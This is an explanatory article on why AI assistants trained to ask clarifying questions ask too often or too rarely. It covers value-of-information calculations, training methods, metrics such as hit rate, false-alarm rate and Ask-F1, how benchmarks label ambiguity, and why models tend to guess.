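# Why AI assistants trained to ask clarifying questions ask too much or too little, and whether the habit transfers

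## What does it mean for an assistant to ask too much or too little?

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks its user, before or during a task, to find out what a request means. Assistants that run on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it) need such questions because people rarely spell out everything they want. "Book a flight to London" leaves out the budget, the departure time and the longest layover the traveller will accept. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value of Information* that no amount of model capability can fill those gaps, because the information has to come from outside the model. A request like this is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the right answer depends on. An underspecified request is ambiguous if it has several distinct readings.

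A model trained to ask clarifying questions may ask when it doesn't need to, or guess when it should ask. Calling either an error requires a standard for when a question is worth asking, and most recent work takes that standard from decision theory.

### Guess, list or ask

Suppose a user asks, "When did the first Harry Potter come out?" The first book appeared in 1997 and the first film in 2001. The assistant can guess that the user means the book and reply "1997", list both dates, or ask which one the user means. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to choose among these responses, and they stress that the best choice depends on the setting. Two dates on a screen take almost no time to read, but a long list of interpretations is a nuisance on a small screen or through a loudspeaker. A question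 adds a turn to the conversation, while a guess causes no trouble unless it is wrong.

Listing an answer for each reading of an ambiguous request works mostly for question answering. An assistant that buys tickets or deletes files can seldom carry out every reading and let the user pick, so it usually has to either act on a guess or ask.

Developers describe the trade-off in similar terms. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to balance the risk of acting on incomplete information against the drawbacks of asking. This instruction leaves open how to strike the balance.

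### The value of a question

The value of a question is the best expected outcome after the answer minus the best expected outcome now. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid a]\Big] - \max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the user's answer, *y* is the assistant's final output, and *U(y)* is how good that output is for the user. The first term averages over the answers the user might give, because the assistant has to decide before it hears one. Dong and colleagues then subtract a penalty *c* for the user's time and effort. Their assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and if no question has a positive net value, it stops asking and acts.

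Suppose that in the Harry Potter case the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the book and 0.3 to the film, and that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Guessing the book then has an expected value of 0.7. If the assistant asks and the user replies, the answer is certain to be right, so asking raises the expected value by 0.3. If the effort of reading and answering the question is equivalent to a loss of 0.1 for the user, asking is still better than guessing.

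Now suppose the user has spent the whole conversation on children's novels, and the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The guess is worth 0.95, so asking can gain only 0.05. That is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking, so asking is now a mistake, even though the wording of the request is as ambiguous as before.

Over-asking is asking when the expected benefit of the answer is smaller than the burden of the question. Under-asking is guessing when the expected benefit of asking is larger than its burden. An assistant can over-ask even when a request is ambiguous, and a test that labels requests only as ambiguous or clear will miss this. Both definitions judge the decision by what the assistant could know at the time. In the second case above, the guess fails one time in twenty. When it does, the user will feel that the assistant should have asked, but by this standard it was still right to guess.

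Some questions give the assistant information without changing its best reply. Suppose it asks whether the user has read the book, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and they would move the probability that the user means the book to 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. "1997" remains the best reply either way, so the value of the question is zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that a question cannot have positive value if its answer leaves the assistant's beliefs, its permissions and the worth of its options all unchanged. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object on similar grounds to the common practice of picking whichever question most reduces uncertainty about the user's intent, because such a question may have no bearing on the task.

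Work on clarifying questions used the same idea before chat assistants were common. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, took about 77,000 posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, each with a question that another member had asked about it. They trained a neural network to rank candidate questions by "expected value of perfect information", which in their version means the usefulness of each possible answer weighted by its likelihood. In one of their examples, a poster wants help with environment variables on Ubuntu, an operating system. Asking for the make of the wifi card is pointless because the answer would not help. Asking whether the poster runs one exact kernel version is nearly as bad, since the likely reply is "no" or "I do not know". Asking which version of Ubuntu the poster has is both useful and easy to answer. Their formula leaves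 out the second term of the one above, the value of acting now. The omission does not matter for ranking questions about a given post, but it means that the method cannot determine whether to ask at all.

### Stakes, longer answers and corrections

If a right answer in the earlier case, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, is worth 10 instead of 1, the guess is worth 9.5 and the question gains 0.5, five times the 0.1 penalty for asking. Making mistakes more harmful has a similar effect. If a right answer is still worth 1 but a wrong one is worth −5, the guess falls to 0.70 and the question gains 0.30. Dong and colleagues vary the reward in a guessing game, where identifying an animal from a set of 100 earns 1 point and diagnosing a patient from a set of 15 diseases earns 10.

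A fixed confidence threshold also works poorly when the stakes vary. Suppose a right answer is worth *R*, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question that settles the matter reduces the payoff by *c*. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the assistant's confidence in its best guess is below 1 − *c*/*R*. If *c* is 0.1, that threshold is 0.90 when *R* is 1 and 0.99 when *R* is 10, so an assistant with a threshold tuned for animals would ask too little about diseases. In experiments by Dong and colleagues on the guessing game, flight recommendation and online shopping, an assistant that calculated the value of each question matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the calculation uses probabilities supplied by the language model itself, and a model that reports 0.95 when it is right only 70% of the time will guess too often even if the rule is sound.

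Interface designers have long used thresholds of this kind. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was below a lower threshold, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was above an upper one, and asked the user if it was in between. The thresholds depended on how good or bad each outcome would be, so they changed with circumstances. If the user was deep in other work, an unwanted calendar window did more harm, and the program needed a higher probability before acting. Horvitz addressed both asking too little and asking too much in one design principle, which recommends using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while taking into account that needless questions bother the user.

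The option of listing also changes the calculation, because "the best expected outcome now" includes it. If a reply with both dates is worth 0.95 (1 minus 0.05 for the extra reading), a question gains only 0.05, even when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. In that case, asking is better than guessing but worse than listing both dates.

People seem to behave roughly this way, at least in imagined scenes. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?" and had them choose the reply. When the bar had many drinks, participants who did not know the customer's taste chose a clarifying question more often than those who had a good idea of it. When the bar had few drinks, the same uncertainty led them to list everything, with no clear change in how often they asked. In a second experiment,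 participants imagined receiving an instruction, such as to fetch a pot from a cabinet, and rated how likely they were to give various responses on a scale of 0 to 100. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points once the instruction became unclear, but further uncertainty added nothing. More serious consequences for mistakes raised them by only about 4.5 points, a small effect in the direction the theory predicts.

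Whether the user can correct a wrong answer matters at least as much as the stakes. A user who gets the wrong date can reply "no, the film", but much of the earlier work assumes that the conversation ends when the assistant answers. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a question or a correction each subtracts 0.1, and corrections always work. An assistant whose guess has a 0.7 chance of being right then averages 0.97 by guessing, because the user has to correct it only three times in ten, and 0.9 by asking first every time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include corrections in their calculation and find that, on a set of ambiguous factual questions, asking often brings no benefit over answering and waiting for a correction. The result would not carry over to a sent email or a non-refundable ticket, because the full case for asking applies when the user cannot undo the action or does not notice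 that it was wrong.

### How models learn to ask

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model by imitation. Developers collect example dialogues in which the assistant asks questions at suitable moments, then adjust the model to make it more likely to produce the replies in the examples. The model therefore tends to copy how often the examples contain a question, and the style of those questions, whether or not each one was worth the user's time and effort.

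*Preference training* uses pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as better, to teach a model to favour the better reply. A common algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO). M R and colleagues describe a version for clarifying questions that simulates several users, each with a different reading of one ambiguous request, and marks as better the question whose answer best helps the model recover each user's reading. How the pairs rank a question against a direct answer matters a lot, because it teaches the model how much asking counts against a reply.

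*Reinforcement learning* has a model try different responses and makes the ones that score well more likely. For clarifying questions, this normally requires a simulated user, a second language model that is given the hidden intent and answers the assistant's questions, because training takes too many thousands of conversations for real people to do. M R and colleagues start from a detailed description of a photograph, remove between 1 and 15 details, and turn the rest into a short request for an image. The assistant questions the simulated user and then writes its own full description, and the reward is the share of missing details it recovers. The assistant holds 32 conversations for each request, and training makes the choices it made in the conversations with above-average rewards more likely.

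The trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the missing details, compared with 27.7% before training, when it could ask one question per missing detail and a simulated user answered every question. When no questions were allowed, the assistant recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking questions rather than from guessing better. But the training fixed the number of questions in advance and the reward did not penalize asking them, so it could teach the model what to ask but did not directly teach it when to stop. When the trained models chose how many questions to ask, they generally asked fewer than there were missing details, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

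Training can combine imitation and reward. Berant and colleagues generate many conversations with a simulated user, score each one for accuracy minus a penalty for every question and every word of the final answer, and fine-tune the assistant to imitate the best ones. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead skip training and calculate the value of a question during the conversation. In a test on planning household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant produced plans that satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and it asked the simulated user roughly a fifth as many questions. This suggests that many of the fine-tuned model's questions were of little use.

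### Transfer

Nobody can train an assistant on every kind of request it will meet, so a trained habit's usefulness depends on transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of request absent from training, with no further training on them. A model that learned to ask about ambiguous trivia shows transfer if it then asks good questions about software bugs, but not if it only does well on new trivia questions. M R and colleagues tested their assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions, and it helped them match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions, than the untrained model did. This is good evidence that practice with a simulated user carries over to real users, but because the task was still describing images, it doesn't show whether the habit transfers to other kinds of request.

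A model trained to ask questions on one kind of request is likely to ask too much or too little on others. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely each reading of the request is, what is at stake, how much of the user's attention the question takes and how easily a wrong guess can be corrected. These factors vary between kinds of request, but training on a single kind holds most of them nearly constant, so a model can score well without taking them into account. It may learn to ask when its confidence is below 0.9, a threshold that is right for trivia but too low for a diagnosis. Or it may learn a cruder rule, such as asking whenever a request is short. That rule can work as well as a sound one in training if the short requests happen to be the ones that need a question. Elsewhere, the model will ask about a short request even when an attached file makes its meaning plain,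 and will guess when a long, detailed request is missing a vital fact.

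## How are the two errors measured, and why does a single number mislead?

The simplest measure of the habit is the *asking rate*, the share of requests on which an assistant asks at least one clarifying question. But a sound rule for when to ask can produce the same rate as a crude one. Suppose 16 out of 100 requests are ambiguous. An assistant that asks about all 16 ambiguous requests and 20 clear ones has an asking rate of 36%, the same as an assistant that picks 36 requests at random.

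Researchers measure how often an assistant asks clarifying questions on ambiguous and clear requests separately. The *hit rate* is how often it asks when a request is labelled ambiguous or underspecified, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often it asks when a request is labelled clear. A low hit rate suggests under-asking, and a high false-alarm rate suggests over-asking. The *selectivity gap* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and it is zero for an assistant that asks equally often on both kinds of request.

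In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report a hit rate of 87.3% and a false-alarm rate of 26.0% for a model they trained to answer questions about financial tables, which gives it a selectivity gap of 61.3 percentage points. A model that always asks has a better-looking hit rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%, so its gap is zero. An untrained model in their comparison that could choose whether to ask had a negative gap, because it asked about 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones.

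Some papers combine the two rates into an accuracy figure, the share of requests on which the assistant chooses correctly between asking and answering. This can favour a model that never asks. About 16% of the requests in the financial set are ambiguous, so a model that never asks chooses correctly on the other 84%. Li and colleagues' model would choose correctly on only 76%, because its false alarms on the many clear requests outnumber its hits on the few ambiguous ones. *CLEAT* (2026) reports both accuracy and hit rate for several methods on IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions. Methods with similar hit rates differ substantially in accuracy. *When and What to Ask* (2026) also uses IN3 and reports the hit rate next to the share of clear tasks that the model answers directly, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

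### Telling requests apart, and being willing to ask

Both rates depend on how well the model can tell ambiguous requests from clear ones, and on how readily it asks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) separates the two with signal-detection theory, which treats an observer as reporting a signal whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. The paper studies when models should act, but the formulas work equally well for asking:

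$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

*H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The sensitivity *d′* measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request. The criterion *c* measures its bias against asking, so a negative value means a bias towards asking. For a hit rate of 87.3% and a false-alarm rate of 26.0%, *d′* is about 1.78 and *c* is about −0.25.

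Suppose a developer finds a 26% false-alarm rate too high and makes the model more reluctant to ask, without changing how well it tells ambiguous requests from clear ones. Assuming the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, lowering the false-alarm rate to 5% would also lower the hit rate to about 56%. The selectivity gap would shrink from 61 points to 51 even though the model's ability had not changed.

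Changing the prompt seems to roughly trade one error for the other. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tests data-science agents, models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, on both ambiguous and fully specified tasks. With a permissive prompt, the agents asked many questions on both. A conservative prompt sharply reduced the needless questions but often suppressed the needed ones too, and the agents silently chose a default interpretation. A developer would therefore prefer the permissive prompt if they tested only ambiguous tasks, and the conservative one if they tested only fully specified tasks.

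### The ambiguous share

How an assistant's questions come across to users also depends on the *ambiguous share*, the proportion of requests that need clarification. If *p* is that share, the fraction of the assistant's questions that fall on ambiguous requests, counting one question per request, is

$$\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

With *p* at 16%, out of every 100 requests, the assistant asks a question on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and about 22 of the 84 clear ones. It asks on 36% of requests, and only 39% of those questions are needed. The table repeats the calculation for a set of trivia questions that Li and colleagues also used, of which 79% are ambiguous, and for an imagined deployment in which 5% of requests are.

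| Ambiguous share | Requests on which it asks | Share of questions needed | Needless questions per 100 requests | Ambiguous requests it guesses on, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 15% | 25 | 1 |
| 16% | 36% | 39% | 22 | 2 |
| 79% | 74% | 93% | 5 | 10 |

The selectivity gap is 61.3 points in every row. A developer who tested this assistant on the trivia set would find almost all of its questions warranted, but about six out of seven would be needless for users whose requests are clear 95% of the time.

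This calculation assumes that the two rates stay fixed. Nobody measured them at 5%, and Li and colleagues trained a separate model for the trivia set. In practice the rates would probably change, since some clear requests look much more ambiguous than others.

Asking is better than never asking only if the benefit of a needed question exceeds the burden of one question divided by the share of the assistant's questions that are needed. When 79% of requests are ambiguous, the benefit has to be about 1.1 times the burden. At 16% it has to be 2.6 times, and at 5% it has to be 6.7 times. When ambiguity is rare, a more reluctant assistant may be better. Suppose 5% of requests are ambiguous and the assistant asks on 56% of those and 5% of clear requests, as in the earlier example. It would ask on fewer than 8% of all requests, and 37% of its questions would be needed. It would also guess on 44%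 of the ambiguous requests, which may be acceptable for trivia but not for payments.

### Whether the question hits the gap

A hit only requires the assistant to ask something. If a user asks for help with Ubuntu but leaves out the version, asking for the make of the wifi card counts as a hit. *Question precision*, the share of questions asked that target something really missing, is stricter, so the "needed" shares in the table probably overstate it.

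Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, combine question precision with recall, the share of the missing pieces of information that the agent's questions resolve. Their score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

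A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them (80%) by asking 50 questions. Its precision is 4 out of 50, or 8%, and its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, so the harmonic mean does much more to discourage an agent from flooding the user with questions.

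But Ask-F1 is still a single number. An agent with 80% precision and 8% recall would also score 14.5%, though it hardly asks. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok-4.20 both score 22%, but GPT-5.3-Codex has 55% precision and 14% recall, while Grok-4.20 has 22% on each. GPT-5.3-Codex would need to ask more, and Grok-4.20 would also need to ask much better questions.

The score can also rank agents in the wrong order for a particular user. Suppose a task has five gaps, and one agent asks a single good question and guesses the rest. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 20%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 33%. Another agent finds all five gaps but asks 50 questions, and it scores 18%. Trinh and colleagues built their tasks so that an agent can't pass without resolving every gap, so the agent with the higher score is certain to fail. Whether 45 wasted questions are worse than a failed task depends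 on the task and the user, which the formula doesn't take into account. Trinh and colleagues also report the pass rate, which helps.

To calculate precision, Trinh and colleagues use a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to decide which questions are on target. It compares each question with a list of the gaps and returns either the missing information or the words "irrelevant question". Checked against human judgements, the model had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected about one valid question in eleven. It also rejects overly broad questions, and it counts a question that covers several gaps as covering only one.

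Bundled questions are a problem for other measures too. *AM-Bench* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to mark whether each agent run contained an explicit request for information, and the researchers audited the marks. In one run, the agent asked in a single message which company to look up, where to save the output and what format to use. That run counts once towards the asking rate, although the user has three questions to answer.

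A well-aimed question is also wasted if the agent does nothing with the answer. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) divides search tasks into checkpoints. For the checkpoints where the agent asks something, it reports how often the question was right, and how often the agent both asked the right question and then passed the checkpoint. A large difference between these figures means that the agent knows what to ask but can't use the answer.

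### Who decides that a request is ambiguous?

All of these measures need a list of requests or gaps that call for a question. People often ignore ambiguous wording, although looking for it is the most obvious way to make that list. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied about 100 dialogues from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, in which pairs of people build structures out of coloured blocks. The Architect can see the target structure and gives instructions, and the Builder places the blocks. Annotators had marked where a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to more than one thing.

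The people in these dialogues asked 182 clarifying questions and another 218 that checked whether something was right. Almost none concerned an ambiguous reference. The players asked about missing details, such as which colour or orientation the blocks should have. When a reference was ambiguous, they usually acted first and then checked. In one dialogue the Architect mentioned "the previous one", the Builder used the wrong block, the Architect objected, and the Builder corrected it and asked "like that?". A language model given the same conversation asked what the phrase meant before doing anything. Across the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the block world, the human players asked no questions about the ambiguity, while six model set-ups asked between 0 and 5 each.

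The human players have a hit rate of zero against these labels, but that doesn't show that they asked too little. A misplaced block is easy to move, and many of the marked phrases came from remarks like "that's perfect", where it hardly matters what "that" refers to. Acting first sometimes led to extensive rework, though, and Madge and colleagues did not measure whether a question would have saved effort overall. Their comparison with models is weaker evidence than their findings about people because the counts are tiny, a single person judged whether the models' questions were relevant, and the models playing the Builder were told in their prompt that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear.

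In other datasets, annotators judge directly whether a request needs clarification. In ClariQ, a set of search queries, two annotators rated each query from 1 (clear) to 4 (most ambiguous), and a third settled disagreements. *CLAM* (2022) and *Unsupervised Question Clarity Prediction Through Retrieved Item Coherency* (2022) both treat ratings of 1 and 2 as clear and 3 and 4 as ambiguous. A cut between 1 and 2 would be as defensible for a user who strongly wants to avoid wrong answers, and it would change the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of queries labeled ambiguous, even if the model stayed the same.

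AmbigNQ, the trivia set in the table, instead counts a question as ambiguous if annotators found more than one answer. "Who plays the white queen in Alice Through the Looking Glass?" qualifies because one actress plays the character and another plays her when young. *Unsupervised Question Clarity Prediction* points out that the same question might not count as ambiguous in ClariQ, because a reply could give both names. So the 79% figure partly reflects a definition that counts questions as ambiguous even when listing the answers would be enough.

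Annotators using the same definition still disagree, mostly about the hard cases. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two authors labelled 80 queries and agreed on all but four. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.875, which is very high. But all four disagreements were among the 20 queries chosen as hard examples of clear queries, a fifth of that group. Models are most likely to over-ask on these queries, and a false-alarm rate measured on them may depend as much on the labels as on the model.

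*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) studied ambiguous questions about pictures. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 79.5% of the time about which questions were ambiguous. The paper argues that annotators can't agree perfectly, because someone who notices only one reading of a question won't see it as ambiguous. Benchmarks usually hide this disagreement by recording one label. For *ECLAIR* (2025), the researchers added a fourth annotator when the first three disagreed about whether a question was needed, and a fifth if that produced a tie. A request that three people found unclear and two found clear therefore gets the same label as one that every annotator found unclear.

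People agree even less about which question to ask. When Rao and Daumé had pairs of annotators choose the best question for a forum post, the annotators rarely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.15). They agreed more about whether a question was valid (kappa 0.58), and about 85% of posts had more than two valid questions. A benchmark that accepts only one reference question will therefore mark many reasonable questions as misses.

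Another approach relies on users' behavior instead of annotators. *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* (2021) treats an ambiguous spoken request as needing clarification if the user was dissatisfied with the system's top guess. It also suggests that a question was unnecessary if the user answered it by choosing the top guess. This approach reflects real users, but it judges the decision in hindsight. In the first Harry Potter case, asking was the right choice, but the user would mean the book seven times out of ten, and the rule would classify each of those questions as unnecessary.

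In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) label tasks by running agents on them. They remove one or two pieces of information from a complete task and have an agent try it several times without asking questions. They call the task outcome-critical if the agent always fails, divergent if it sometimes succeeds, and benign if it reliably fills in the missing information. This measures the value of a question better than any judgement about the task's wording. But the label depends on the agent, so a question that GPT-5.2 needs to ask may be unnecessary for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On software tasks labelled outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, while Sonnet solved 45%.

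### Benchmarks where something is always missing, or questions are free

Trinh and colleagues' benchmark has 300 tasks, each with three to five planted gaps. Because it includes no clear requests, it can't provide a false-alarm rate or a selectivity gap. Question precision penalizes an agent for asking about the wrong thing, but not for assuming that something is missing, since something always is. An agent that looks for gaps in every task could do well here and then pester users whose instructions are complete. Trinh and colleagues also exclude gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. This makes the scoring cleaner, but it removes the unclear requests on which guessing would be better than asking.

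All 285 tasks in LHAW have had something removed too, although 70 of them are benign. The instructions also warn agents that the task "may be missing critical information" and tell them to ask the user for any missing details. The asking rate therefore shows how an agent behaves after a warning, and it may well ask less without one. Ambig-DS avoids the first problem by including the fully specified tasks. A language model classified most of the needless questions on those tasks as being about style, information already in the prompt or the data, or guidance outside the task's scope.

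A simulated user answers at once and never loses patience. If the benchmark also attaches no penalty to asking, any question that might improve the result is worth asking, so the success rate can't reveal over-asking. But asking more doesn't reliably improve the work. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), success on software tasks levelled off as the number of questions grew, and the share of questions the user could answer fell.

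Clarifying questions can also do harm that none of these metrics capture. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 180 participants read an assistant's responses, some of which contained an erroneous paragraph. When the assistant had asked clarifying questions first, participants agreed with the erroneous paragraph 66% of the time, compared with 57% when it had not, and reported the error 30% of the time instead of 38%. People may check an assistant's work less when it asks questions because it seems more careful.

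Pu and colleagues come closer to measuring over-asking directly. They had a language model read each run in which an agent asked the user something and apply a list of flags, three of which make up a category called over-clarification:

- *Redundant questions*: the agent asks the same or nearly the same question again, or asks for information it has already received.
- *Unnecessary questions*: the agent asks about something that the task description already states.
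- *Excessive cost*: the agent asks at least three questions and the improvement in its performance is small for that number, with a cost-efficiency score below 0.3.

The flag for redundant questions catches agents that are right to ask at first but then don't stop, a kind of over-asking the hit rate misses. *When and What to Ask* has a similar measure, the share of conversations in which the model asks a question after it has everything it needs. The flag for excessive cost is much less sensitive. Agents that asked anything averaged between one and two questions per run, so most runs could not trigger it, and it does not catch a single question that interrupts someone for no benefit. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not assign a value to the user's time.

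How the flags are grouped also affects the totals. If an agent asks for a file name that it could have found by listing the folder, the flag counts under badly targeted questions and not toward the over-clarification rate. The rates also cover only runs with at least one question, so the under-clarification rate leaves out runs in which the agent guesses throughout and never asks.

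## Why do models still guess when the request is unclear?

Language models rarely ask clarifying questions unless someone has trained or told them to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 575 ambiguous questions from AmbigNQ, the trivia set described above (the paper calls it AmbigQA). The model that asked for clarification most often did so on 4.9% of the questions, and six of the ten did so on 0.5% or fewer. Guessing was probably the right choice in some cases, but several features of how models learn and work make them more likely to guess even when a question would help.

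### Labels that stop at the next reply

In preference training, an annotator usually reads the conversation so far and ranks candidates for the assistant's next reply. If the request is "When did the first Harry Potter come out?", one candidate might be "1997" and another "Do you mean the book or the film?" The clarifying question looks incomplete beside "1997" because the annotator never sees the better answer that the question would have led to.

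In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that models presume one interpretation because of such single-turn labels. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues make the same conjecture in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They add that annotators' preferences may differ from those of users. For instance, annotators may favour a long answer that covers every possibility because they don't have to search it for the part that applies to them.

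Herlihy and colleagues show that judging a reply by a single turn undervalues clarifying questions, using simulated users who want film recommendations. Each user has up to four requirements but may state only some of them, and a recommendation scores higher the more requirements it meets. A clarifying question scores nothing on the first turn because it recommends nothing. One turn later, the conversations that began with a question did much better, especially when the user had stated at most one requirement. GPT-4 still answered most requests directly, and its direct answers to the vaguest requests were its longest, padded with explanations and extra recommendations. Herlihy and colleagues measure the user's effort by the length of the assistant's reply, which understates the effort a question requires because it leaves out the work of answering it.

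In at least one preference dataset, questions are less common in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones in UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of ranked replies. The count covers every kind of question, including a polite "Anything else?", so it's only a rough guide to clarifying questions.

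The same paper trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on these preferences and had it play the supporter in emotional-support conversations. The model agreed less with human supporters about when to clarify as the preference training went on. But it asked clarifying questions in 0.5% of its turns before this training and 0.9% after, a difference within the margin of error, while the human supporters did so in about 3%. So there is good evidence that these labels disfavour questions, but much weaker evidence that they make clarifying questions rare, since the model hardly asked any before the preference training.

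### Judging a question by what it leads to

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy, double-turn labels, in which the annotator answers the clarifying question, sees the assistant's next reply, and only then decides which option was better. They tried it on trivia questions with simulated annotators. For each request, a model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each request comes with a set of correct answers, and a simulated user for each one replies to the clarifying questions with that answer in mind. A second model then answers each user. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they had in mind, and the direct answer's score is the share it satisfies straight away. These scores determine which reply DPO, the preference-training algorithm described earlier, treats as better.

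If one user means the Harry Potter book and another means the film, answering "1997" scores 0.5 because it is right only for the book. Asking which one they mean scores 1 if the assistant then gives both users the right date, but only 0.5 if it still gets the film's date wrong. Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

The table shows how well the answers matched what the users had in mind, measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as a percentage. The single-turn labels come from a model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences.

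| Model | Always answers | Always asks, single-turn labels | Always asks, double-turn labels | Chooses, double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 |

Double-turn labels beat single-turn labels by 4 to 6 points in the two columns where every candidate reply was a question. This shows that single-turn labels are bad at picking out useful questions, but it doesn't test whether they favour answers over questions, which is the suspected cause of under-asking.

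The gains from asking may also be inflated. With clarifying questions, Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one correct answer, where there should be little to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help in general. Another explanation is that the simulated user knows the answer and gives hints in its replies. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that stated the answer outright, but the remaining replies could still narrow down the possibilities.

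The models that could choose between asking and answering are a better test of under-asking. After fine-tuning on examples alone, they asked questions on 12% to 43% of requests, and double-turn labels raised this to between 56% and 61%. But even with those labels, Llama 2's choices about when to ask agreed with human annotators' ambiguity labels only slightly more often than chance, at 53.7% compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. A separate model trained only to decide when to ask reached 59.0%, but using it led to slightly worse answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their own model had learned to skip questions when it couldn't make use of the reply.

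Later methods score replies on more than one exchange. *CollabLLM* (2025) samples possible continuations of the conversation after a reply and scores the reply by how well those full conversations meet the user's goal. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) scores each question separately, because a single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which questions were good. A question gets an immediate reward for the new information it draws out, up to a cap, plus a "lookahead value" for what it makes possible later. If it draws out nothing new, it gets the average lookahead value at that point in the conversation, minus a penalty for the wasted turn. Questions therefore get credit before the final answer, which single-turn labels can't provide.

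### Recognising a gap without asking about it

A model might also guess because it hasn't noticed that the request is unclear. Su and Cardie tested this by giving their ten models the 575 ambiguous trivia questions and 425 clear ones, once with a prompt to answer each question and once with a prompt to judge whether it was ambiguous. The table shows the results for six of the models. The two Claude models are version 3.5 in the paper's text but version 4.5 in one of its tables.

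| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks on ambiguous questions | Asks on ambiguous questions, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

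Every model except GPT-4 recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than one in twenty. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing", though "knowing" overstates what some of the models could do. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it could barely tell them apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet are better examples. They called ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, yet asked almost no clarifying questions when answering.

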